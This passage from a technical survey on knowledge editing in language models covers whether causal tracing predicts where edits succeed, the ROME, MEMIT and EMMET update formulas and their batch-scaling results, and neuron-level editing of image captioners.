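$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%.

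Hase and colleagues then used regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure needs care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at that layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Paraphrases are a better test. For them, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3%.

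The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for a different way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. Most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them, so the team repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in only a few layers. For these facts, the choice of layer alone explained 92.7% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this only to 92.9%.

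### Other versions of the editing task

Tracing might still be a good guide for other kinds of edit. For example, knowing where a model stores a fact could be more useful for erasing the fact than for writing a new one. Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the task, each with four editors (ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five). The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column shows how much more variation is explained when tracing is added to the choice of layer, for the editor with the largest gain.

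| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the usual task) | Make "Sweden" probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable even with noise on the subject | 3.2 |

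Fact forcing has little practical use, but Hase and colleagues included it because it uses the same noisy input and target as causal tracing. It was also the task where tracing helped most, though the choice of layer still mattered far more. When they fine-tuned five layers, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this to 66.6%.

### How both results can hold

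The layer-and-token sweep and the fact-by-fact comparison can both be right. Here is an invented example with three facts and three layers.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Tracing effect, fact C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Edit success, every fact | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

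Averaged over the facts, the tracing effect and edit success are both highest at layer 8, as in the sweep. But fact A has its largest tracing effect at layer 5, and editing it there would work less well than editing it at layer 8. Within any single layer, edit success is the same for all three facts, so the tracing effect can't predict it.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact because it overrides what other layers contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A large enough addition to the running state at one layer can outweigh the rest. ROME's search for the new value favours such an addition because it is set up to make the model output "Paris" regardless of what later layers add for "Seattle".

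Hase and colleagues' explanation is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If they are, even a perfectly accurate trace wouldn't show which of them to edit. But Hase and colleagues found their own explanation puzzling, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

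Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with drawing attention to feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But they object to using it to choose which layer to edit.

### Locating the lookup instead of the output

Causal tracing measures how much a component affects the final answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that this is the wrong thing to measure. In their account, some feed-forward layers look up a fact and add it to the model's representation of the subject, and later components extract the fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that track only the output tend to select these later components. Editing them can change the answer to one kind of prompt while leaving the original fact available to others.

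They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who each played one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's state after each layer. The layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly were the ones adding the sport to the state. CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they first identified the components that write the answer to the output, and then the feed-forward layers that feed those components.

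The team then fine-tuned only the lookup components to change which sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They repeated this with components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, and the whole model. The lookup, traced and random selections had the same number of trainable weights.

Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to a new question format. On multiple-choice questions, models with these edits gave the new sport more often than models edited using any other selection, by a margin of over 40%. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, as much as 63% of the supposedly overwritten information came back, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

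These results are more direct evidence about where facts are stored than ordinary edit success is, because an edit can succeed by overriding a fact that remains elsewhere in the model. If the old answers return after retraining on other athletes, the weights must still have held much of that information. Probes also support this conclusion, since they could still decode the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing. But this test is less independent, because the lookup layers were chosen using the same kind of probe.

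The advantage of editing the lookup layers varied by task. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions, but the retraining test didn't distinguish the methods because none of the edited models recovered the old facts.

Guo and colleagues present their work as a reply to Hase and colleagues, and it shows that some ways of locating facts can improve edits. But the two studies measured different things. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole dataset, edited by fine-tuning and tested how robust the changes were. They didn't test whether locating an individual fact shows where to edit it. The two teams largely agree about causal tracing, because Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by it and similar methods often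 did no better than updating the entire model.

### Tests on newer models

Researchers keep finding that models recall facts in the same general place. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the feed-forward layers that mattered were early-to-middle ones, at the subject's last token. When Park and Jo tried editing the diffusion models at different layers, the best layers overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so they chose their edit layers by measuring edits directly.

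The exact layer is much less stable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but the variation is a problem for any method that edits one layer, because all three prompts express the same fact. Further training can also move the peak. *Moir* (2026) reports a shift from layer 8 to layer 14 in Qwen3 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, though it still uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit.

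The layers that tracing identifies also depend on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances of the rule had theirs in layers 13 to 15. Changing a rule in all its forms may therefore require editing more than one place.

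Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) report the most thorough recent test of layer choice in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. Using the corrected version of ROME, they edited each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. The table shows edit success in percent for three of their comparisons, including the two in which a fixed layer did worst. WikiBio is a dataset with longer texts.

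| Model and dataset | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 100.0 | 98.7 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 89.0 | 82.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 93.0 | 85.4 | 68.2 |

On most of the other datasets, the best fixed layer came within about two points of the best layer for each fact, so finding the right layer for each fact, which tracing had seemed to make possible, would bring only a small benefit. The researchers could choose a good fixed layer from a small sample of facts, and it usually worked on other datasets too, though not on other models.

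Datta and colleagues also propose a less compute-intensive way to choose the layer. They compute the gradients for the old and new answers and pick the layer where the two are most similar. On average this improved the combined score by only about 2% over causal tracing, and on WikiBio it still fell well short of the best fixed layer in GPT-2 XL, at 74.8%. Causal tracing did beat choosing layers at random, so it has some value as a rough guide. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports only a tiny gain from tracing in the vision-language version of Gemma3, with 95.2% edit success for the traced layers and 94.8% for the last three.

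Tracing is also slow. On WikiBio, it sometimes took about as long as editing at every layer and measuring which one worked best.

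## MEMIT: changing thousands of facts in one batch

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, by Meng, Bau and three co-authors, introduces MEMIT, a method for inserting thousands of facts at once. Like ROME, MEMIT treats a feed-forward layer as a linear memory, but it computes one joint update for all the facts, allows a small error in each, and spreads the change over several layers.

### Why exact constraints fail at scale

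ROME's exact constraint is easy to meet for one fact, but a matrix can meet only a limited number of these constraints at once. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 of them can be linearly independent. With more keys than that, an exact solution generally doesn't exist.

Problems arise well before that limit because some keys are nearly parallel. In ROME's two-dimensional example, the edit should shift the layer's output for the key $(1,1)$ by $(-1,1)$. Suppose the batch also contains the key $(1,0.9)$, whose output should stay the same. Only one change to the matrix meets both conditions, and it shifts the output for the ordinary key $(0,1)$ by $(-10,10)$. The update has to shift the outputs for other keys about ten times as much as the edit required because it must separate two almost identical inputs.

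### The least-squares update

MEMIT replaces the constraint with a penalty. Let $K$ hold the keys of all the new facts as columns, and $V$ the values the layer should return for them. The residuals are $R = V - WK$, one column per fact. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathrm{tr}(\Delta C_0 \Delta^T) + \|\Delta K - R\|^2$$

The first term measures how much the layer's output changes for keys from ordinary text, as in ROME. The second adds up how far the new facts miss their values. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero:

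$$\Delta C_0 + (\Delta K - R)K^T = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = R K^T (C_0 + K K^T)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists whenever $C_0$ is invertible, even if two of the new keys are identical.

The matrix $C_0$ is ROME's key covariance multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, so $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$. For GPT-J, MEMIT sets $\lambda$ to 15,000. In effect, ordinary text counts as much as 15,000 keys, and each new fact counts as one.

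### Inserting the new and preserving the old

The scale of the covariance cancels out in ROME, but in MEMIT it determines how much of each edit gets in. For a batch of one fact with key $k$, the MEMIT update is ROME's update multiplied by

$$\frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = k^T C_0^{-1} k$$

In the two-dimensional example, $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ gives $q = 1.25$, so the edit makes only 56% of the wanted change. For the key $(1,1)$, the layer returns about $(0.44, 1.56)$ instead of $(0,2)$. If $C_0$ is a tenth as large, $q$ rises to 12.5 and the edit makes 93% of the change. The last column of the table is the sum of the squared output changes for the example's five ordinary keys.

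| $C_0$ | Share of the wanted change | Disturbance of ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (exact) | 100% | 1.60 |
| diag(0.4, 0.1) | 93% | 1.37 |
| diag(4, 1) | 56% | 0.49 |
| diag(40, 10) | 11% | 0.02 |

The MEMIT team found the same trade-off when they varied $\lambda$. Higher values improved locality and fluency but lowered edit success and generalization, and the combined score peaked when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

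### The algorithm

In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had shown the largest role for feed-forward layers. It works in three steps.

1. **Find a target state for each fact.** MEMIT adds a trial vector to the model's running state at the last subject token after layer 8. As in ROME, gradient descent adjusts the vector to make the new object probable, here over 25 steps. The vector's length may not exceed three-quarters of the length of the original state. ROME searches for the output of one feed-forward layer, whereas MEMIT searches for the whole state, to which several layers can contribute.
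2. **Edit layer 3.** MEMIT collects the layer's keys for all the facts and takes one-sixth of the gap between each target and the present layer-8 state as the residual. It then computes $\Delta$ and changes the matrix.
3. **Recompute and move up.** The change in layer 3 alters the keys in later layers as well as the state at layer 8, so MEMIT runs the model again. Layer 4 receives one-fifth of the remaining gap, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 receives all that is left.

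With $z$ as the target state, $h^{(L)}$ the present state at the last edited layer $L$, and $l$ the layer being edited, the residual is

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(L)}}{L - l + 1}$$

If every layer produced its full share, each would supply one-sixth of the change. A least-squares update produces less, but recomputing the gap lets later layers make up part of the shortfall. If each of the six layers produced 56% of the change assigned to it, as in the toy example, and their contributions simply added up, about 82% of the wanted change would reach layer 8.

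MEMIT spreads the update across a range of layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In the MEMIT paper's tests, editing more layers within that range improved edit success, generalization and locality. Edits to late feed-forward layers or to attention did considerably worse.

MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make 10,000 edits in GPT-J, and 6.5 of those hours were spent finding the target states. The team computed these states one at a time, although they are independent and could be computed in parallel.

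### Scaling to 10,000 facts

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" tests how many facts a model can take by inserting between 1 and 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. Contradictory requests, such as two different sports for the same athlete, were removed first. The paper compares MEMIT with MEND, with ROME applied to one fact after another, and with fine-tuning of a single layer under a penalty on large weights.

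ROME worked well up to 10 facts but was declining by 32. MEND began to decline at 6 facts and lost all effect before 1,000. For small batches, ROME generalized better than MEMIT at a slight cost in locality, probably because ROME's constraint inserts the full value. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts, including results for the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX. All columns except fluency are percentages under CounterFact's comparative rule.

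| Model and editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Combined | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-J**, unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| **GPT-NeoX**, unedited | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 | 620.4 |
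| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 606.4 |

MEND's high locality score is misleading because MEND barely changed the model. ROME's three scores near 50% are no better than random guessing between the two objects. Text from the ROME-edited model also had almost nothing in common with reference articles about the new objects (a similarity score of 3.3, down from 29.4 before editing). The fine-tuned model scored well on single words but could no longer write usable text.

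MEMIT also lowered locality in GPT-J by almost ten points, compared with about four for a single ROME edit in the earlier tests. The comparative rule is lenient too, but MEMIT also did well on zsRE, where the correct answer had to be the model's top prediction. After 10,000 zsRE edits, success was 96.7% and generalization 89.7%, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%.

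The team also tried two practical cases. They inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections for Congress and state governors into GPT-J, with 100% edit success and 94% generalization. They then taught the model which constellations 289 stars belong to, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

Joint updates still work on newer models. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that batch editing of Llama-3-8B remained effective at 10,000 CounterFact facts, whereas MEMIT applied to one fact at a time broke down much earlier. The paper also derives a sequential version that exactly matches the joint update when it edits a single layer. Editing five layers of Qwen3-8B, this version reached 91.3% edit success after 10,000 facts. Generalization was only 49.0%, under a rule that required the new object to be the top prediction.

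### Some relations are harder to edit

Editing performance on CounterFact varies widely between kinds of fact, which an average doesn't show. The MEMIT team picked the 27 relations with at least 300 records and edited 300 facts for each. MEMIT had a better overall score than fine-tuning and MEND on every relation, but all the editors had difficulty changing which sport an athlete plays. For that relation, and for which company owns a product, MEMIT's results also showed a trade-off between generalization and locality.

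Mixing different kinds of fact in a batch had little effect on MEMIT's score. The team combined pairs of relations, such as people's citizenship and countries' official languages, in batches of up to 700 facts. Each mixture scored close to the average of the two relations' separate scores, whether or not the relations had similar types of subjects and objects.

### One objective behind ROME and MEMIT

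MEMIT uses a softer constraint than ROME and edits several layers instead of one, so the scaling results can't show which of these changes helped. Gupta and colleagues separated the two changes. They describe both methods as solutions to one preservation-memorization objective, which keeps the layer's outputs for old keys while making it return new values for new keys. ROME requires the layer to return the new values exactly, while MEMIT requires only an approximate match.

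When ROME and MEMIT edited a single layer, one fact at a time, their combined scores were nearly identical. On GPT-J both scored 92.3, and on Llama-2-7B ROME scored 91.7 and MEMIT 90.9. MEMIT could handle large batches in a single layer, up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. In those two models, spreading the edit over several layers helped only with larger batches. In Llama-2-7B, a single layer could take 256 facts, and spreading the edit didn't help even with larger batches.

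Gupta and colleagues then derived the missing combination, a batch update with exact constraints, which they called EMMET:

$$\Delta = R\,(K^T C_0^{-1} K)^{-1} K^T C_0^{-1}$$

This formula is the same as ROME's when there is only one fact to edit. Editing several facts together requires inverting $K^T C_0^{-1} K$, a matrix with one row and one column per fact. The inverse doesn't exist if any key is a linear combination of the others, and computing it is numerically unstable when keys are nearly parallel. Gupta and colleagues therefore added 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix.

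This correction makes the constraint soft again. By a standard matrix identity,

$$R\,(K^T C_0^{-1} K + 0.1\,I)^{-1} K^T C_0^{-1} = R K^T (0.1\,C_0 + K K^T)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is MEMIT's update with a tenth of the weight on old keys, which corresponds to the 93% case in the two-dimensional example. In practice, EMMET and MEMIT differ mainly in how strongly they protect ordinary text. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that both methods reach the same peak score, but EMMET needs a larger weight on preservation to reach it.

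In batches of up to 10,000 facts, the two methods performed almost identically. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact edits would do less harm to a model's general abilities, but both methods caused similar damage on four language tests. Their explanation is that matching a key exactly brings little benefit, because each key is an average over several contexts and real prompts produce slightly different keys. The identity above suggests another reason. The experiments used the stabilized EMMET, so they never tested an exact constraint.

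### Several edits to one subject

MEMIT works poorly when a batch contains several facts about the same subject. As in ROME, the key depends on the subject and the words before it, so "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" produce the same key. The two facts need different values, but a matrix can return only one value per key. If two facts with residuals $r_1$ and $r_2$ share the key $k$, the MEMIT formula gives

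$$\Delta k = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2}\cdot\frac{2q}{1+2q}$$

The layer's output therefore moves toward the average of the two target values, which may not express either fact. The filter in the 2022 scaling experiment didn't exclude such cases, because it removed only requests that gave one subject two objects for the same relation.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect with 100 relations from Wikidata. In one dataset all the facts were about John Smith, and in the other each fact was about a different person. For the John Smith facts, edit success dropped sharply at a batch size of two and was below 50% at ten. With all 100 facts in one batch, success was between 27% and 38% on four models, compared with 99% or more for distinct subjects. Fine-tuning did about equally well on both datasets, which supports the view that shared keys cause the problem.

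Rewording a prompt to put the relation before the subject, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", makes the keys for different relations somewhat different. On a small Qwen2.5 model, edit success was higher when the keys in a batch were farther apart.

As a repair, Dong and colleagues group the facts by subject and search for a single value that makes all of a subject's new objects probable:

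$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is the relation of the $j$-th fact. The conflict disappears because each key now has one value, and later attention layers can extract the right object for each relation. At batch sizes where MEMIT's success fell to about 50%, merging kept success above 90%. With 100 facts, merging's success was only 51% to 71%, and 32% to 44% on paraphrases. The method therefore suits a few changes to a person's record much better than a complete rewrite. When each fact has a different subject, it performs the same as MEMIT.

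### Errors from spreading the residual

MEMIT finds the desired change at the last edited layer but makes part of it in earlier layers. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes edits less accurate, because the best change at layer 3 isn't a scaled-down copy of the best change at layer 8.

An experiment on 200 CounterFact facts added each layer's share of the residual to that layer's output, without editing any weights. At the last layer, this raised the probability of the new object by almost 100 percentage points. At the first edited layer, the increase was less than 10 points in all three models tested. When the residual was computed separately for each layer, it worked almost perfectly at all of them.

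This comparison is harsh on MEMIT, which never relies on the first layer's small share alone to change the answer. The direction of the changes is better evidence. The farther a layer was from the last one, the less the output with the spread residual resembled the output with a residual computed directly for that layer.

Li and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error in the weights. The limit grows with batch size and with the distance $L-l$, but as they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the error itself grows. The limit is also looser than necessary, because their proof replaces the factor $(L-l)/(L-l+1)$, which is always below 1, with $L-l$. Their separate measurements, which showed larger errors with larger batches, are more convincing than the theorem.

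Their fix, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and computes a residual directly for each. Two layers are enough because little remains to be changed once two have been edited. When the team edited Llama-3-8B layer by layer with direct residuals, the search took 25 steps at layer 4, 11 at layer 5 and fewer than one on average at layer 6.

The table shows MEMIT's scores without and with BLUE after 2,000 CounterFact edits, in percent.

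| Model | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 94.1 | 51.6 → 83.8 |
| GPT-J | 98.6 → 99.7 | 95.5 → 96.9 | 63.6 → 74.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7 → 98.3 | 85.8 → 88.7 | 60.5 → 67.1 |

The gains on Llama-3-8B are large, but Li and colleagues inserted the facts in 20 consecutive batches of 100 rather than in one joint update, so the scores also reflect damage that builds up from batch to batch. They took the scores for MEMIT without BLUE from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

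Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, propose editing a second group of layers much higher in the model. They applied the unembedding matrix to LLaMA-7B's intermediate states on 10,000 prompts and compared how the old and new answers ranked. The old answer rose in rank relative to the new one in the low layers, at the subject's last token, and again in the upper layers, at the end of the prompt. MEMIT edits only the low layers. Their method, JEEP, applies MEMIT's formula to both groups and coordinates the two searches so that the updates don't conflict. In tests with up to 10,000 facts on GPT-J and LLaMA-7B, they report better results than existing editors in every setting.

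## Replacing a concept in image captions by editing a few neurons

ROME and MEMIT treat the second feed-forward matrix as one memory and slightly change nearly all of its entries. Other methods treat neurons as separate units and rewrite the output vectors of only a few. Rewriting about five of these vectors was enough to make an image captioner describe a white cat as a white monkey.

### Knowledge neurons

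The approach started with text. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value $\bar k_i$ and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin":

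$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar k_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar k_i)}{\partial k_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of the right answer when neuron $i$ has activation $x$. As written, the integral equals $P(\bar k_i) - P(0)$, which is how much that probability falls when only this neuron is set to zero. The team approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron can also score highly because it helps with grammar or word choice. To filter these out, the team used about nine differently worded prompts per fact and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the cutoff for each relation until an average of two to five neurons per fact remained. The final average of 4.13 is therefore partly a result of the procedure and doesn't show that so few neurons store a fact.

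Setting the activations of a fact's selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2% either way. The selection was also fairly specific, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. The right answer kept about 71% of its probability with a fact's neurons switched off, so much of the fact must depend on other parts of the model.

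Most of these neurons were in the top layers, whereas causal tracing later pointed to the middle layers. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, while ROME edits the layer's output at the last token of the subject.

To change a fact, the method adds scaled word embeddings to the chosen neurons' output vectors, according to *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Whenever one of these neurons is active, it then adds more of the new answer to the model's state. The method has worked badly on larger models. In the paper's tests on GPT-J, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, edit success was 17% to 21%, slightly lower than the unedited models' scores on the same prompts.

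### Neurons that connect images to words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) searched for comparable neurons in an image captioner. They took a language model trained only on text, left its weights unchanged, and connected it to an image encoder through a single linear layer. The language model's early layers did not contain recognisable text, so the linear layer had not already translated the images into words.

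*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) summarizes earlier work that found the translation from image to text happened in the model's deeper layers. Certain neurons there responded consistently to particular visual concepts and affected the words of the caption. A model trained without images could apparently reuse neurons it had learned from text.

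An earlier method computes a gradient-based score for every pair of neuron and image patch (a small square of the image). Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, considered this too slow and replaced the gradients with a direct calculation.

### The contribution score

The calculation uses a neuron's direct effect on a token's score, the quantity that Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had used to interpret GPT-2's output vectors. Each layer only adds to the running state, so the final score of token $t$ splits into separate terms. With $h^{(0)}$ as the state before the first layer and $L$ as the number of layers, it is

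$$u_t\cdot h^{(L)} = u_t\cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_{l} u_t\cdot a^{(l)} + \sum_{l}\sum_i k_i^{(l)}\,(u_t\cdot w_i^{(l)})$$

The last sum has one term for each neuron, and this term is the contribution score:

$$s_{i,t}^{(l)} = k_i^{(l)}\,(u_t\cdot w_i^{(l)})$$

A neuron's contribution to a token is its activation multiplied by the score that its output vector gives to the token. The activation is measured where the model is about to write the word, so for "cat" in the caption "a white cat", it is measured right after "a white". One normal run of the model provides all the activations, and the scores can be computed from the weights alone.

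The score measures only a neuron's direct contribution to the output. It leaves out the neuron's indirect effect through later layers, as well as attention and the rescaling that the model applies before the unembedding matrix. Ranking by this score therefore favours neurons that directly promote the word, even if other neurons recognised the cat.

The team applied the method to two captioning models. LLaVA passes 256 image vectors to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, and InstructBLIP passes 32 to the smaller Vicuna-7B. The team asked both to describe photographs "in few words". For each noun in the caption, the team ranked neurons from all layers together and called the highest-scoring ones multi-modal neurons.

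### Testing the selected neurons

One LLaVA caption described a church with a steeple in the snow. The new method's top-ranked neuron for "church", in layer 31, gave its highest scores to "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" and "Kirchen". The gradient-based method picked neurons whose top tokens were mostly word fragments unrelated to churches. Across 1,000 photographs, the similarity in meaning between the nouns and the neurons' top tokens in LLaVA was 0.794 for the new method and 0.652 for the gradient-based one.

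This comparison strongly favours the new method, because its contribution score includes $u_t\cdot w_i$, a factor the gradient-based method lacks. Ranking neurons by this score selects those whose output vectors promote the noun, so their top tokens will usually resemble the noun.

Other tests depend less on the selection rule. In LLaVA, the neurons activated most strongly on the image patches that showed the object the noun named. InstructBLIP compresses the picture into too few vectors for this test. When the team shuffled the patches before feeding them to the language model, the top neurons for a noun stayed largely the same. However, the team counted only nouns that appeared in the captions both before and after shuffling, so the result leaves out words that disappeared.

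An edit has to work on new images, so it matters whether different pictures of the same thing activate the same neurons. The team compared the top 100 neurons across five images whose captions shared a noun. The overlap was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP. With the gradient-based method, it was mostly below 10% in LLaVA and mostly below 30% in InstructBLIP. Much of the ranking still changes from image to image, and an edit computed from one photograph uses the neurons ranked highest for that photograph.

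The last of these tests measured specificity. Averaged over ten tokens, LLaVA's selected neurons had a contribution score of 2.333 for related concepts and 0.014 for random ones. In InstructBLIP, the scores were 1.774 and 0.008. These differences are large, but a neuron can have a low score for a random word because its output vector doesn't favour that word, even when the neuron is highly active. To leave captions of other images unchanged, the edited neurons need to have low activation when the concept is absent. The team's more relevant evidence is a comparison within single images, in which the top neuron for one noun had a lower score while the model was writing other nouns.

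### Noise in the output vectors

To test whether the top five neurons for a noun cause the model to write that noun, the team added random noise to those neurons' output vectors. Before this change, LLaVA had described one photograph as a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. The results depended on the noun.

| Neurons given noise | Caption afterwards |
|---|---|
| Tree | Fragments repeating "Hamon's Garden" |
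| Branches | One long nonsense word |
| Leaves | A tree with spreading branches, and Homosassa, Florida |
| Sky | A tree, possibly a palm, with colourful leaves |
| Five random neurons | Unchanged |

For "leaves" and "sky", the chosen word disappeared and the caption stayed fairly readable, but the model produced gibberish for the other two nouns. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 5,120 entries, so a typical noise vector had a length of about 36. An active neuron multiplies that vector by its activation and adds the result to the state, which can easily disrupt the text.

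Five random neurons are a weak control, since most neurons are nearly inactive at any moment, and noise in the output vector of an inactive neuron has no effect. Five equally active neurons that write other words would have been a better comparison. The experiment shows that the selected neurons matter for the caption, but not whether this is because they write a particular noun or because disturbing any active neurons would affect the caption.

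### Pushing an output vector toward another word

Random noise moves the state in no particular direction. For an edit, the team wanted to move it away from the old word and toward a new one. Let $v_0$ and $v_1$ be the unembedding vectors of the old and new words. For each selected neuron, the algorithm searches for a change $\Delta w_i$ to the output vector that lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = k_i\,(w_i+\Delta w_i)\cdot(v_0-v_1) + \beta\,\|\Delta w_i\|$$

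The first term is the neuron's contribution to the old word minus its contribution to the new one, and the second penalises long changes. The activation $k_i$ stays fixed at its value for the chosen image, so the model doesn't have to run during the search. If $\Delta w_i$ isn't zero, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = k_i\,(v_0-v_1) + \beta\,\frac{\Delta w_i}{\|\Delta w_i\|}$$

The search starts at zero, where the norm has no unique gradient. Software normally treats the gradient as zero there, so for a neuron with positive activation the first step goes straight along $v_1-v_0$. The penalty then pulls back along the same line, and no later step leaves it. With learning rate $\eta$, each step lengthens the change by

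$$\eta\,\big(k_i\,\|v_1-v_0\| - \beta\big)$$

This amount doesn't depend on how large the change already is. If the amount is positive, the output vector keeps moving until the search stops. If it is negative, the change stays close to zero. The penalty slows the movement and excludes weak neurons, but the number of steps determines where the movement ends.

An invented example uses the team's usual settings: a learning rate of 0.001, a penalty weight of 4 and 1,000 steps. Let $v_0=(3,0)$ and $v_1=(0,4)$, which are 5 apart. A neuron with activation 1.5 moves $0.001\times(1.5\times5-4)=0.0035$ per step, so it has moved about 3.5 after 1,000 steps and 7 after 2,000. A neuron with activation 0.5 hardly moves, because $0.5\times5=2.5$ is less than the penalty weight.

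A squared penalty, $\beta\|\Delta w_i\|^2$, would behave differently. Its pull grows with the length of the change, so the search settles at

$$\Delta w_i = \frac{k_i\,(v_1-v_0)}{2\beta}$$

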